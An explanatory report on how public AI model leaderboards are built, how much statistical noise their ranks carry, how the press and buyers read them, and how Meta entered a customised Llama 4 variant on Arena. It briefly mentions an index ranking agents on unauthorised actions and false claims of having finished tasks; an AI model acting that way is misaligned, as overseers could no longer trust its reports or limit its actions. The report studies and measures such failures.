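# How Public AI Model Rankings Shape Deployment, Regulation and Lab Priorities Despite Noise

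## How public AI rankings are made and how much noise a rank carries

A public AI ranking is an ordered list, open to anyone, of AI models or the companies that build them. Most rankings compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers started them to find out whose model did best on a shared set of problems. Now businesses also consult them before choosing a model, labs quote them on launch day, newspapers report changes in the order, and governments have used them when deciding what to fund, buy or ban.

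Every position in such a list is an estimate based on a limited number of votes, questions or graders. A fresh sample of the same size would give somewhat different numbers and often a different order. Statisticians call this variation noise. It matters a great deal when ten models score within a point or two of each other, which is common at the top, and hardly at all when one model is far ahead of the next. The size of the noise, and whether anyone can calculate it, depends on the method behind the list.

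### Votes, tests and panels

The best-known ranking by crowd vote is Arena, which started as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model and keeps updating the list, which makes it a leaderboard in the strict sense. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model appears. Arena may show new and leading models more often than others, and it reweights the votes so that this extra sampling does not bias the scores.

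Other rankings come from batteries, which combine several benchmarks into one number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A current example of a battery is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the main laboratories. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 as a weighted average of nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. One test has 3,000 factual questions, while another has only 40 science problems. The company runs some tests once per model and others three or five times.

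Report cards rank companies by their practices. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, and Mistral ranked last with an F. The noise in a report card comes from disagreement among a few graders, so the formulas below, which are for votes and test questions, do not apply directly.

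### What an Arena score means

Arena's scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. It gives each model *i* a single number θᵢ for its strength and assumes that only the difference in strength decides how often one model beats another. In the notation of Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, the chance that model *i* wins a vote against model *j* is

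P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

The software searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding the same amount to every strength would change nothing, so someone has to fix the zero point by convention. Arena also stretches the numbers onto the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, where the formula becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(gap/400)).

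A 400-point gap between two models' ratings means ten-to-one odds that the higher-rated model wins. With a 100-point gap, it wins about 64% of the votes that produce a winner, and with no gap, each model wins 50%.

The table below lists entries near the top of the overall ranking for the week of 31 August to 6 September 2026. The scores, intervals and vote counts come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena results by a Chinese technology site. The last column gives the result of the formula.

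| Place | Model | Score (95% interval) | Votes | Leader's chance of winning a vote against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ±5 | 27,189 | – |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 ±4 | 72,099 | 50.3% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1504 ±11 | 2,906 | 50.4% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 1502 ±4 | 60,103 | 50.7% |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1499 ±10 | 3,240 | 51.2% |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 ±3 | 76,015 | 51.3% |
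| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 ±4 | 61,238 | 51.9% |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 1494 ±9 | 5,125 | 51.9% |
| 9 | Claude Opus 5 (high) | 1493 ±5 | 35,174 | 52.0% |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 ±5 | 24,064 | 52.2% |

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, where the standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. The standard error is therefore about 2.6 points for the first-place model and 2.0 for the second. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 2.6² + 2.0², or about 3.3 points. The observed gap of 2 points is only 0.6 times that. The lead would have to be about 6.4 points to pass the usual 95% test.

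With no other evidence, the odds that Claude Fable 5 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 are still somewhat better than two to one. But the votes cannot settle which model is ahead, and even if the 2-point lead were exactly right, the leader would win only 503 votes in a thousand, where an equal model would win 500. Millions more votes would settle the order, but a 2-point lead would still make very little difference.

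Next to each score, Arena publishes a range of positions that it calls the rank spread, known more generally as a rank interval. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose entire score interval lies above its own. The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit exceeds its lower limit. Claude Fable 5's score interval runs from 1502 to 1512. Five other models in the table have upper limits above 1502, so its rank interval is first to sixth, or wider if a model further down the full list has a very broad score interval. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in eighth place, is one of the five because it has few votes and therefore a broad score interval. Claude Opus 4.6 without the high setting is two places higher but isn't one of the five, because 76,015 votes have determined its score to within 3 points.

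Claude Fable 5.1, a new entry in third place, has the least certain rank. It had 2,906 votes, and its interval of 1493 to 1515 is compatible with any rank from first to at least eleventh.

Elsewhere on Arena that week, the gaps were real. On the list for front-end web development, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entered at 1797 ±24, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 1762 ±16 and Claude Opus 5 at 1688 ±8. Its 109-point lead over third place means winning about 65% of votes between the two models, far more than sampling error would explain. Arena treats the top two models as tied because their intervals overlap slightly. But the 35-point gap between them is 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, which is about 14.7 points, so it passes the usual test for statistical significance. Treating every overlap as a tie is cautious and will sometimes miss a real difference.

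A confidence interval also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, and one score per model may not be enough. Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena comparisons in 116 languages. Nearly two-thirds of the decisive votes cancelled out, and even the top 50 of the 52 models were statistically hard to separate on the single global scale. Some of this is noise, but some is probably because people want different things from a chatbot. If so, the global score averages over their different preferences, and more votes would not resolve the disagreement.

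The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers found Bradley–Terry rankings accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. They warned that a newer model could look stronger than it is, and preferred Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports. Arena has since added a correction for models with fewer battles, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the public release of its ranking code. Reweighting can remove bias, but a score based on few votes remains uncertain, which is why Claude Fable 5.1 has a margin of ±11.

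Oyarhoseini and colleagues searched for the most influential votes in a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Removing five of them, or reversing three, put a different model on top. This mostly reflects how small the lead was, since five votes can only change the winner when the top models are nearly tied. On MT-Bench, a smaller set of human judgements, changing the top model took 92 removals out of 3,355. Thirty random changes barely altered the overall order in any of the datasets. When the researchers also required the two models' intervals to separate, the number of changes needed rose about thirteenfold on average. Their result is better evidence of how few votes someone would need to manipulate a close race than of how much the ranking varies on its own.

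### Noise in a test score

With a benchmark the calculation is simpler. If a model truly answers a share *p* of all possible questions of a certain kind, and the test draws *n* of them at random, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a true accuracy of 80% and 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.16/500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. With 50 questions, the number the network company Cisco used to test the Chinese model DeepSeek, the standard error would be 5.7 points at the same accuracy. Small tests also add noise to an index that combines several tests. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks in which a model works at a computer's command line, carries 15% of the weight in the Intelligence Index. At a 50% pass rate, a single run has a standard error of 6 points, which contributes 0.9 points of uncertainty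 to the index. Artificial Analysis repeats the runs, which reduces this uncertainty somewhat.

Picking the highest of many scores adds a further error, which biases the winner's score upward. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 80% and take separate tests of 500 questions, their scores will scatter around 80% with a standard error of 1.8 points. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top score will be about 2.75 points too high on average. The leaderboard will show a winner near 83% even though all ten models are equally accurate. This is called the winner's curse, a name from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

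Real leaderboards give every model the same questions, and this helps. If a test happens to contain easy questions, all the scores rise together and the differences between them hardly move. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that testers use this by taking the difference between two models question by question, which statisticians call a paired comparison. The standard error of the difference is then

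SE(A−B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r ),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results across questions. With separate tests *r* is zero and the standard error of the difference, in the example of 500 questions, is 2.5 points. With shared questions and a correlation of 0.5 it falls to 1.8. The same correlation among all ten equal models would cut the expected overstatement of the winner from 2.75 points to about 1.9. The curse shrinks, but it does not go away.

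Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, computed the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On most benchmarks it is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which corresponds to a correlation near 0.5 between the two models. A gap between two typical models should therefore be at least about 3.5 points to be convincing on 500 questions at around 80% accuracy. A smaller gap can be convincing between closely related models, such as successive versions of one model, because they may agree on nearly every question. For the same reason, Wang argues that a single error bar per model cannot serve for every comparison on a leaderboard.

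Language models also add noise because they choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Wang separates this prediction noise from the noise due to the choice of test questions, and finds that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons, which compare models question by question. Testers with enough computing power can reduce it by running each question several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% need a gap of 11 points to be told apart if the tester treats their results as coming from separate tests. Pairing reduces the required gap to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

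Many published scores come from a single run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software repairs, using three models and two sets of supporting software. A single-run score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 points depending on which run was used. The standard deviation still exceeded 1.5 points when the models were set to their least random mode. Reported improvements of 2 or 3 points on this benchmark may therefore be noise.

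The textbook formula can also understate the error. It assumes that questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage or translate one question into many languages. Miller recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic models to account for these groups. The correct standard error was three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test, and nearly twice on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in many languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing which found that standard errors from typical testing set-ups were 40 to 60% too small. If that holds generally, accurate confidence intervals would be between 1.7 and 2.5 times as wide as the published ones, where intervals are published at all.

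### How often the winner is the best model

These calculations concern idealised tests, but the most thorough check uses real leaderboard records. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) took the task-by-task results behind 14 benchmarks from five families, covering software engineering, customer service, instruction following and general chat quality. For each benchmark, they drew a random subset of the tasks, with repeats allowed, and ranked all the models on it. They then recorded how far the top model's score on the subset exceeded the same model's score on the full set. They repeated this 5,000 times per benchmark. The average excess, rescaled for the smaller number of tasks, estimates how much of the published top score is due to luck.

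The correction to the winner's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. It was largest on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues tested the method by splitting each benchmark in half, choosing the winner on one half and rescoring it on the other. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. They warn that the method can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise.

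The researchers' snapshot of SWE-bench Verified held 173 entries, each a model together with its supporting software. Two tied for first place with 79.2%, of which an estimated 0.9 points was luck. When the researchers re-ranked the entries on subsets of the tasks, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place entry came first 26.4% of the time. Each leader's 80% rank interval ran from first to sixth, and the usual 95% interval would be wider. The researchers could not use the data to order the 13 entries in the top tier, and with 95% intervals that tier grew to 24.

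News coverage tends to follow new records, but on SWE-bench Verified many of the records set in 2025 were small improvements. The top score rose 13 times that year, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500. Seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9 points of luck that Xu and colleagues estimate in the current leaders' score, though the luck in each earlier record may have been different. Even so, solving four more tasks seems too little to justify calling a model the best in the world at coding. The full uncertainty is larger than these estimates, because Xu and colleagues used one fixed set of recorded answers, which leaves out the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

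*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests how often the top-ranked model is truly the best on the list. It uses simulated data that imitate the Open LLM Leaderboard, a large public ranking of freely downloadable models, so the true order is known. When the simulation drew new questions, the reported winner was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The paper then adapts a method that replaces the single winner with a set of models that contains the true best at least 95% of the time. Those sets held between 8 and 35 models.

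The 0% figure is lower than pure guessing would give, which is less surprising given that "best" here means best by any margin. Among thirty nearly identical models, the best one leads by a tiny amount, and a test of ordinary size is unlikely to detect it. Someone who wrongly picks the reported winner from such a group usually loses very little. The result therefore seriously weakens the claim "this is the best model" but has much less bearing on the decision "we will use this model". It matters more when first place itself brings a prize, such as a headline, a contract or a place in a national programme.

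The winner's curse also inflates scores before they reach a leaderboard, when a developer tries many prompts or settings and reports only the best result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines this practice on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and finds that it can overstate performance enough to change which system one would deploy.

### The harness

There is more than one correct way to run a test, which the calculations so far don't account for. Testers use a harness, the software and settings that put the questions to the model and read its answers. Two competent testers can run the same benchmark with different harnesses and get different scores.

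*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, August 2026) measured how large this effect can be. In the study, 12 freely available models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four well-known benchmarks in 26 configurations. The configurations differed in the order of the answer options, the wording and labelling of the prompt, and the method of reading the answer. In 24 of them, the model wrote an answer and software extracted it. In the other two, the software looked up which option the model gave the highest probability, without having it write anything. Testers use all of these configurations in practice, and Parupudi designed none of them to confuse a model.

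Four models came first under at least one configuration. Gemma 4 31B, from Google, won 16 and Qwen3 14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, won eight, with wide median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 questions respectively. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B won one configuration each, by one question and three questions respectively, so two of the four models came first only in near-ties. A small formatting change was enough to switch the winner between Gemma and Qwen: in two otherwise matching prompts, Gemma won when the answer options were labelled with letters and Qwen won when they were labelled with digits, under all six orderings of the options.

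Gemma's score ranged from 31% to 89% across the grid. The lowest score is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but it is hard to believe that changing the configuration erased the model's knowledge. Much of the drop comes from the two configurations that read probabilities, a method that seems to suit some models poorly. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from answers the software failed to parse, so part of the spread may reflect how well a model handles a format. A reader who rejects probability reading for chat models can exclude those two configurations, which leaves two winners instead of four. The winner still depends on a choice that few leaderboard readers would think to ask about.

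Adding questions to a benchmark reduces sampling noise but not harness effects. A test of a million questions with lettered options would rank models very precisely, but only on questions with lettered options. The study also found that the questions that best distinguish strong models from weak ones tend to be the ones whose results change with the harness. Shortened benchmarks, which keep the most informative questions to save money, may therefore be more sensitive to the harness than the full versions.

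Parupudi does not claim that these findings apply to the strongest commercial models or to tests in which an agent works through a long task, and it is unclear how far they do. The evidence for coding agents points to a smaller effect. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two recent models through three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. For the same model, the pass rate differed between harnesses by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, and some of that difference could easily be luck. The cost differed far more, with up to a 40-fold difference in the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process and customers pay for) used per solved task.

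An agent can also fail a task because it ran out of time or its machine had too little memory. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, reset its time, processor and memory allowances for version 4.0 and reports fewer timeouts and errors as a result. The number of questions can vary too. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. If the 23 missing problems were unusually hard or easy, leaving them out could shift a score by several points, which is more than most of the margins by which models set records in 2025.

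### Errors that no interval includes

Random noise pushes scores up as often as down and shrinks as data accumulate, whereas bias pushes scores in one direction and remains however much data is collected. Bias appeared in May 2026, for example, when Arena began counting votes from ordinary conversations with one model that it had turned into contests between two. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena added a term for each effect to its Bradley–Terry calculation. If Arena had not corrected for these biases, the extra votes would have narrowed the confidence intervals without making the scores more accurate.

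Gaming is deliberate bias. A company can test many versions of a model in private and publish the best result, which tends to overstate the model's ability because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky ones (the winner's curse). *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticises this practice on Arena. A company can also train a model on material that resembles the test.

A ranking can also measure the wrong thing precisely. Arena's votes record which answer readers preferred, and they may prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. Tests can have the same problem. Until September 2026, Arena scored how well agents respond to correction by checking whether they fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so an agent that made no mistakes earned nothing. Arena then changed the definition to include every turn it could judge. In October it made a similar fix to its measure of how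 agents handle command-line errors, and reported that many models shifted. Confidence intervals around the old scores would not have revealed these flaws. Also in October, Arena opened an Alignment Index, which ranks agents on failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. An agent may rank differently on that index than on general popularity.

Someone about to act on a ranking can use this distinction to decide whether to collect more data. More votes, questions or runs reduce random noise, and the amount needed is predictable. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the winner's curse takes about four times as many tasks. If the problem is bias or the wrong target, buying more data wastes money.

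### Tiers hold better than first places

Rankings still carry some information. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 entries share the top tier, and Xu and colleagues could divide the full list into 15 tiers. Even with 99% intervals, the top tier held only 29 entries. The leaderboard is therefore useful for cutting a long list of candidates down to a short one. Two of the 14 benchmarks, the telecom part of Tau2-Bench and the pooled LiveBench score, also had a clear winner, with one model alone in the top tier.

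Rankings can also stay much the same when the method changes. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade answers on three of its tests and updated a fourth test at the same time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index and that the same models stayed on top. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, so a change that has little effect on most models can still matter to a particular company.

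In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six benchmarks. Using methods from educational and psychological testing, they estimated a general ability that shows up across all six and ranked the models again by it, adjusting for influences such as who had submitted each model and how that contributor had tuned it. The new order resembled the old one fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Kendall's τ, a stricter measure, was 0.66, which means that about 83% of all pairs of models kept their order. Around 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly forty models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

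That last figure reflects more than random noise, which alone would probably have left more than one of the forty in place. Hardy and colleagues replaced the published average with a different quantity instead of repeating the old measurement with new questions, and some models moved because they had been good at something the new quantity leaves out. Many of the 4,000 entries are also variants or blends of a few base models, so the top of the list is unusually tightly packed. But the cause makes little difference to anyone deciding between the top few models, because their order depended on measurement choices that were open to reasonable dispute. Those choices mostly did not affect which models were in the top tenth.

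Tiers are stable only if the models were run through the same harness. In Parupudi's grid, a change of configuration reversed the order of 29% of all model pairs on average, and Mixtral 8x7B, which ranked eleventh out of twelve under the standard configuration, came first under another.

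## How the press and buyers read leaderboards: coverage in 2026

In *The World's Best AI Models Have a New King*, published in the Moroccan newspaper La Nouvelle Tribune on 21 July 2026, Elmarhar (2026) reported that Anthropic held the first five places on Arena, led by Claude Fable 5, and was "dominating almost everyone else". Two of Meta's Muse Spark models came next, and in web development Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic. The article gives no scores, vote counts or margins of error, and it doesn't explain that the rankings come from visitors' votes.

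Anthropic was strong. In early September it still had seven of the top ten models, a result that sampling error is unlikely to produce. But the margins were tiny, and "dominating" suggests wide ones. Muse Spark 1.1, in tenth place that week, would be expected to win about 48% of its decisive votes against Claude Fable 5.

IT之家's weekly digest prints intervals and vote counts. Its September edition states that Arena measures users' preferences rather than absolute ability, and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties. The digest follows this rule for first place, calling the two leading models close, but not further down the list, where small rank changes give a weekly column something to report every week. It reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max fell two places to 22nd, but two new models entered above it that week, which alone would account for the drop. On the coding list, the same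 model fell four places to 30th with a score of 1520, the same score as the models in 26th and 28th place. The digest also praises GLM-5.3 Flash for climbing two places to ninth, with 1,274 votes and a margin of error of ±17.

*Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (Levytam, 2026), a launch story published on 29 October, put the model's first place in the headline and its score of 59 in the summary, with no margin of error in either. The summary also mentions that Google at first gave access only to selected cyber defenders. In this case the emphasis on first place began with Artificial Analysis, the company that makes the ranking. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had appeared a day earlier and announced a one-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5.

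Some coverage explains how rankings are made. When Artificial Analysis overhauled its Intelligence Index in January, the trade publication VentureBeat reported which tests the company had removed and why a ranking needs new tests as models improve.

These four articles are examples rather than a survey, and none comes from a large general news organisation. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) cites broader research on AI journalism. An analysis by Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found that coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value, while a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil found less hype than that. Neither finding shows how often newspapers print an interval next to a rank.

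### New tests, new headlines

A ranking can also change because the people who run it change the tests. Artificial Analysis did this three times in eight weeks in autumn 2026.

| Date | Index version | Main change | Top of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | 4.1.1 | New grading models | Claude Opus 5 (63) |
| 4 September | 4.2 | Two tests added, one removed | Claude Fable 5.1, then GPT-6 Astra |
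| 7 September | 4.3 | Two tests replaced | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (both 53) |
| 27 October | 5.0 | Two tests added, three upgraded, three removed | Claude Opus 5.5 (58), then GPT-6 Astra (57) |
| 28 October | 5.0 | None; Gemini 4 Carbon entered | Gemini 4 Carbon (59) |

Claude Opus 5 had 63 points when Artificial Analysis (2026) put it first in August. A month later it had 51, because the tests had become harder. Anyone who compared the two numbers without checking which version of the tests each came from would think the model had gotten worse.

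The order changed as well. In the first September revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Three days later it replaced two tests that carried 15% of the weight, and the two models tied. Astra had the highest score on one of the new tests and beat Fable 5.1 by 7 percentage points on the other, which probably helped it catch up. Both versions are reasonable ways to measure a model, but a journalist would have reported Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra on 5 September and a tie on 8 September.

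At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced that Google was back among the top three laboratories, with a model that matched GPT-6 Astra at 53. Four weeks later, under version 5.0, Argon scored 50 and Astra 57. Google was still third among the laboratories, but its model no longer matched OpenAI's.

The October revision had its largest effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best of them trailed the overall leader by 12 points under version 5.0, up from 3 under version 4.3, although no open model had become worse. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 25 percentage points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science and at least 18 behind on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of real programming work. Version 5.0 introduced both tests and gave each 15% of the weight, so they account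 for at least 6.4 of the 12 points.

The new version may well have exposed a real gap that the old one missed. Easy tests hide differences between strong models because they all score near the maximum, and public questions can leak into training data. The size of the gap also depends on which models count as open. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights, and the best models with released weights were 26 points behind. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models could be falling behind on all of these measures, but to show that, someone has to run old and new models on the same test rather than compare results from different ones.

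Artificial Analysis said it made its revisions partly to prevent gaming. It raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% before September to 60% in version 5.0. A simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this, using a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. When the simulated evaluator kept its benchmarks private, scores moved closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks and further away on a few. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, since they chose the customers' needs and the benchmarks' weights themselves.

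Gemini 4 Carbon's one-point lead is also too small to establish a winner, given ordinary noise. Based on the task counts Artificial Analysis publishes, the limited number of tasks gives the index a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.5 points. This estimate leaves out AA-Briefcase, an office-work test whose chess-style score needs a different calculation. The error in the difference between two similar models is probably about as large. The lead was also short-lived, with three newer models ahead of Carbon by 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

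In the same October results, Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% on a test of 3,000 factual questions, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had a rate of 50%, a difference far too large to be noise. The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know. For a hospital or a law firm, this difference would be a better headline than the one-point lead, but avoiding such guesses counts for only 5% of the index.

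### What developers choose to announce

Journalists also get test results from developers' own launch announcements. Baack and colleagues went through the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and recorded every benchmark mentioned. They found 231, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. The most popular, a set of mathematics competition problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

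This makes it hard to compare models fairly using announcements. A developer with hundreds of tests to choose from can quote those on which its model did best, so the winner's curse applies again, and error bars would not reveal it. Developers had also wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results. They described the same test in different ways, too. LiveCodeBench measures programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test, and some called it a test of reasoning.

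Known errors did little to discourage them. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions Baack and colleagues counted came after that report.

An independent index gives every model the same tests, so developers can't choose them. It can also drop the tests that developers like to quote. The four most popular benchmarks in the 2025 announcements were AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro. Artificial Analysis dropped the other three in January 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September, and by then the best models had little room left to improve on GPQA Diamond. These changes went against the developers' marketing, which counts in the ranking company's favour.

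Safety is missing from the announcements. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias or for resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the longer technical documents where developers usually put such results. Developers may therefore have run these tests, but a reporter working from the announcement would not have seen the results. Independent rankings may fill part of the gap. On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a separate Safety Index, which scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

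### How people choose a model

VentureBeat describes the Artificial Analysis rankings as "closely watched by developers and enterprise buyers". That is plausible, but there is much less evidence about whether those buyers choose the top-ranked model.

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students, about how they pick models. All eight distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway, as what one called "a prior to somehow limit my search space".

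The detailed counts only partly support that summary. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one as a filter, so "used them anyway" seems to describe about three people. All eight preferred voting sites such as Arena to fixed tests, but the interviewers had shown them a comparison of the two, and for several participants this preference was probably a first impression.

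The researchers' answers about what they did instead are more convincing. Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from people they trusted, and most tried models out on their own work. Cost influenced five researchers' choices. Once they had a model that was good enough, they tended to keep it for the next project. Several waited weeks or months before trying a new leader, and by then the rankings had often changed. Seven wanted leaderboards to show costs, and some asked for confidence intervals to tell which differences were real.

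Rankings did put direct pressure on researchers in natural language processing. All three said that reviewers expect a paper to compare its method with the best current models. One participant said reviewers had asked for larger models than a university could afford to run. In such a field, an unreliable first-place ranking can determine which model other scientists spend their budgets on, whether or not they believe the ranking.

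Rankings may also reach the other researchers indirectly, since a colleague who recommends a model could have found it on a leaderboard. Dave and colleagues include both a direct route from the scores and an indirect route through the news in their simulation. They point out that the real effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same buyer would have done without the ranking.

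Eight academics aren't representative of corporate purchasing departments. A large company can afford to do much more of its own testing, and it has stronger reasons to stay with a supplier once it has signed a contract, approved the product's security and trained its staff. Some of its managers may also want to hear that they are getting the best model in the world. Interviews with students don't show which of these factors matters more.

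Prices give some indirect evidence. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 but cost $1.04 per test task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. In September Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, at $7.63 and $3.26 per task respectively. In October the ten highest-scoring models cost between $0.96 and $13.04 per task. Buyers can notice price differences this large without first working out whether a one-point difference in quality is real.

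Buyers also don't have to pick a single model. In October, GitHub, which sells programming tools, released Copilot Fusion, a service that divides work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It scored 2 points below Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index for coding agents, at half the cost per task. Artificial Analysis evidently expects many customers to want more than the overall ranking, since the home page of its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* offers a tool for building their own benchmark and another that recommends models by intelligence, speed and cost.

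Between 6 August and 18 November, the sole lead of the Intelligence Index changed hands at least four times, and one of the leaders, Gemini 4 Carbon, was not yet on general sale when it took first place. A business that always deployed the top model would have faced repeated testing and retraining for gains that were sometimes smaller than the noise. It seems unlikely that many companies did this, but confirming it would require purchase records.

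The published rank may not describe the product a customer uses. Models now have effort settings, which control how long they work on a problem, and rankings usually feature the highest. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5.0 at launch with 58 points at maximum effort, for $10.04 per task. At low effort it cost $0.98 and scored 35. A customer with little more than a dollar to spend per task would have got a better score from the third-placed model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 at maximum effort for $1.27.

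## Meta's Llama 4 and private testing on the Arena leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta advertised an Arena score for Llama 4 that came from a different model than the one it released.

### Two versions of Maverick

Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on 5 April. The launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), claimed that Maverick was the best value in its class, citing a score of 1417 on LMArena, as Arena was then called. It attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" of the model. That version ranked second on the leaderboard, where the downloadable Maverick was not yet listed.

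Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on Arena than anywhere else. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the models' uneven quality on online services that were still setting them up, and denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Neither statement explained why Meta had entered a separate version on Arena.

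LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including the requests, answers and votes. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena criticised Meta for not making clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and promised new rules. By 12 April the released version ranked 32nd. According to AINews, several older models beat it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

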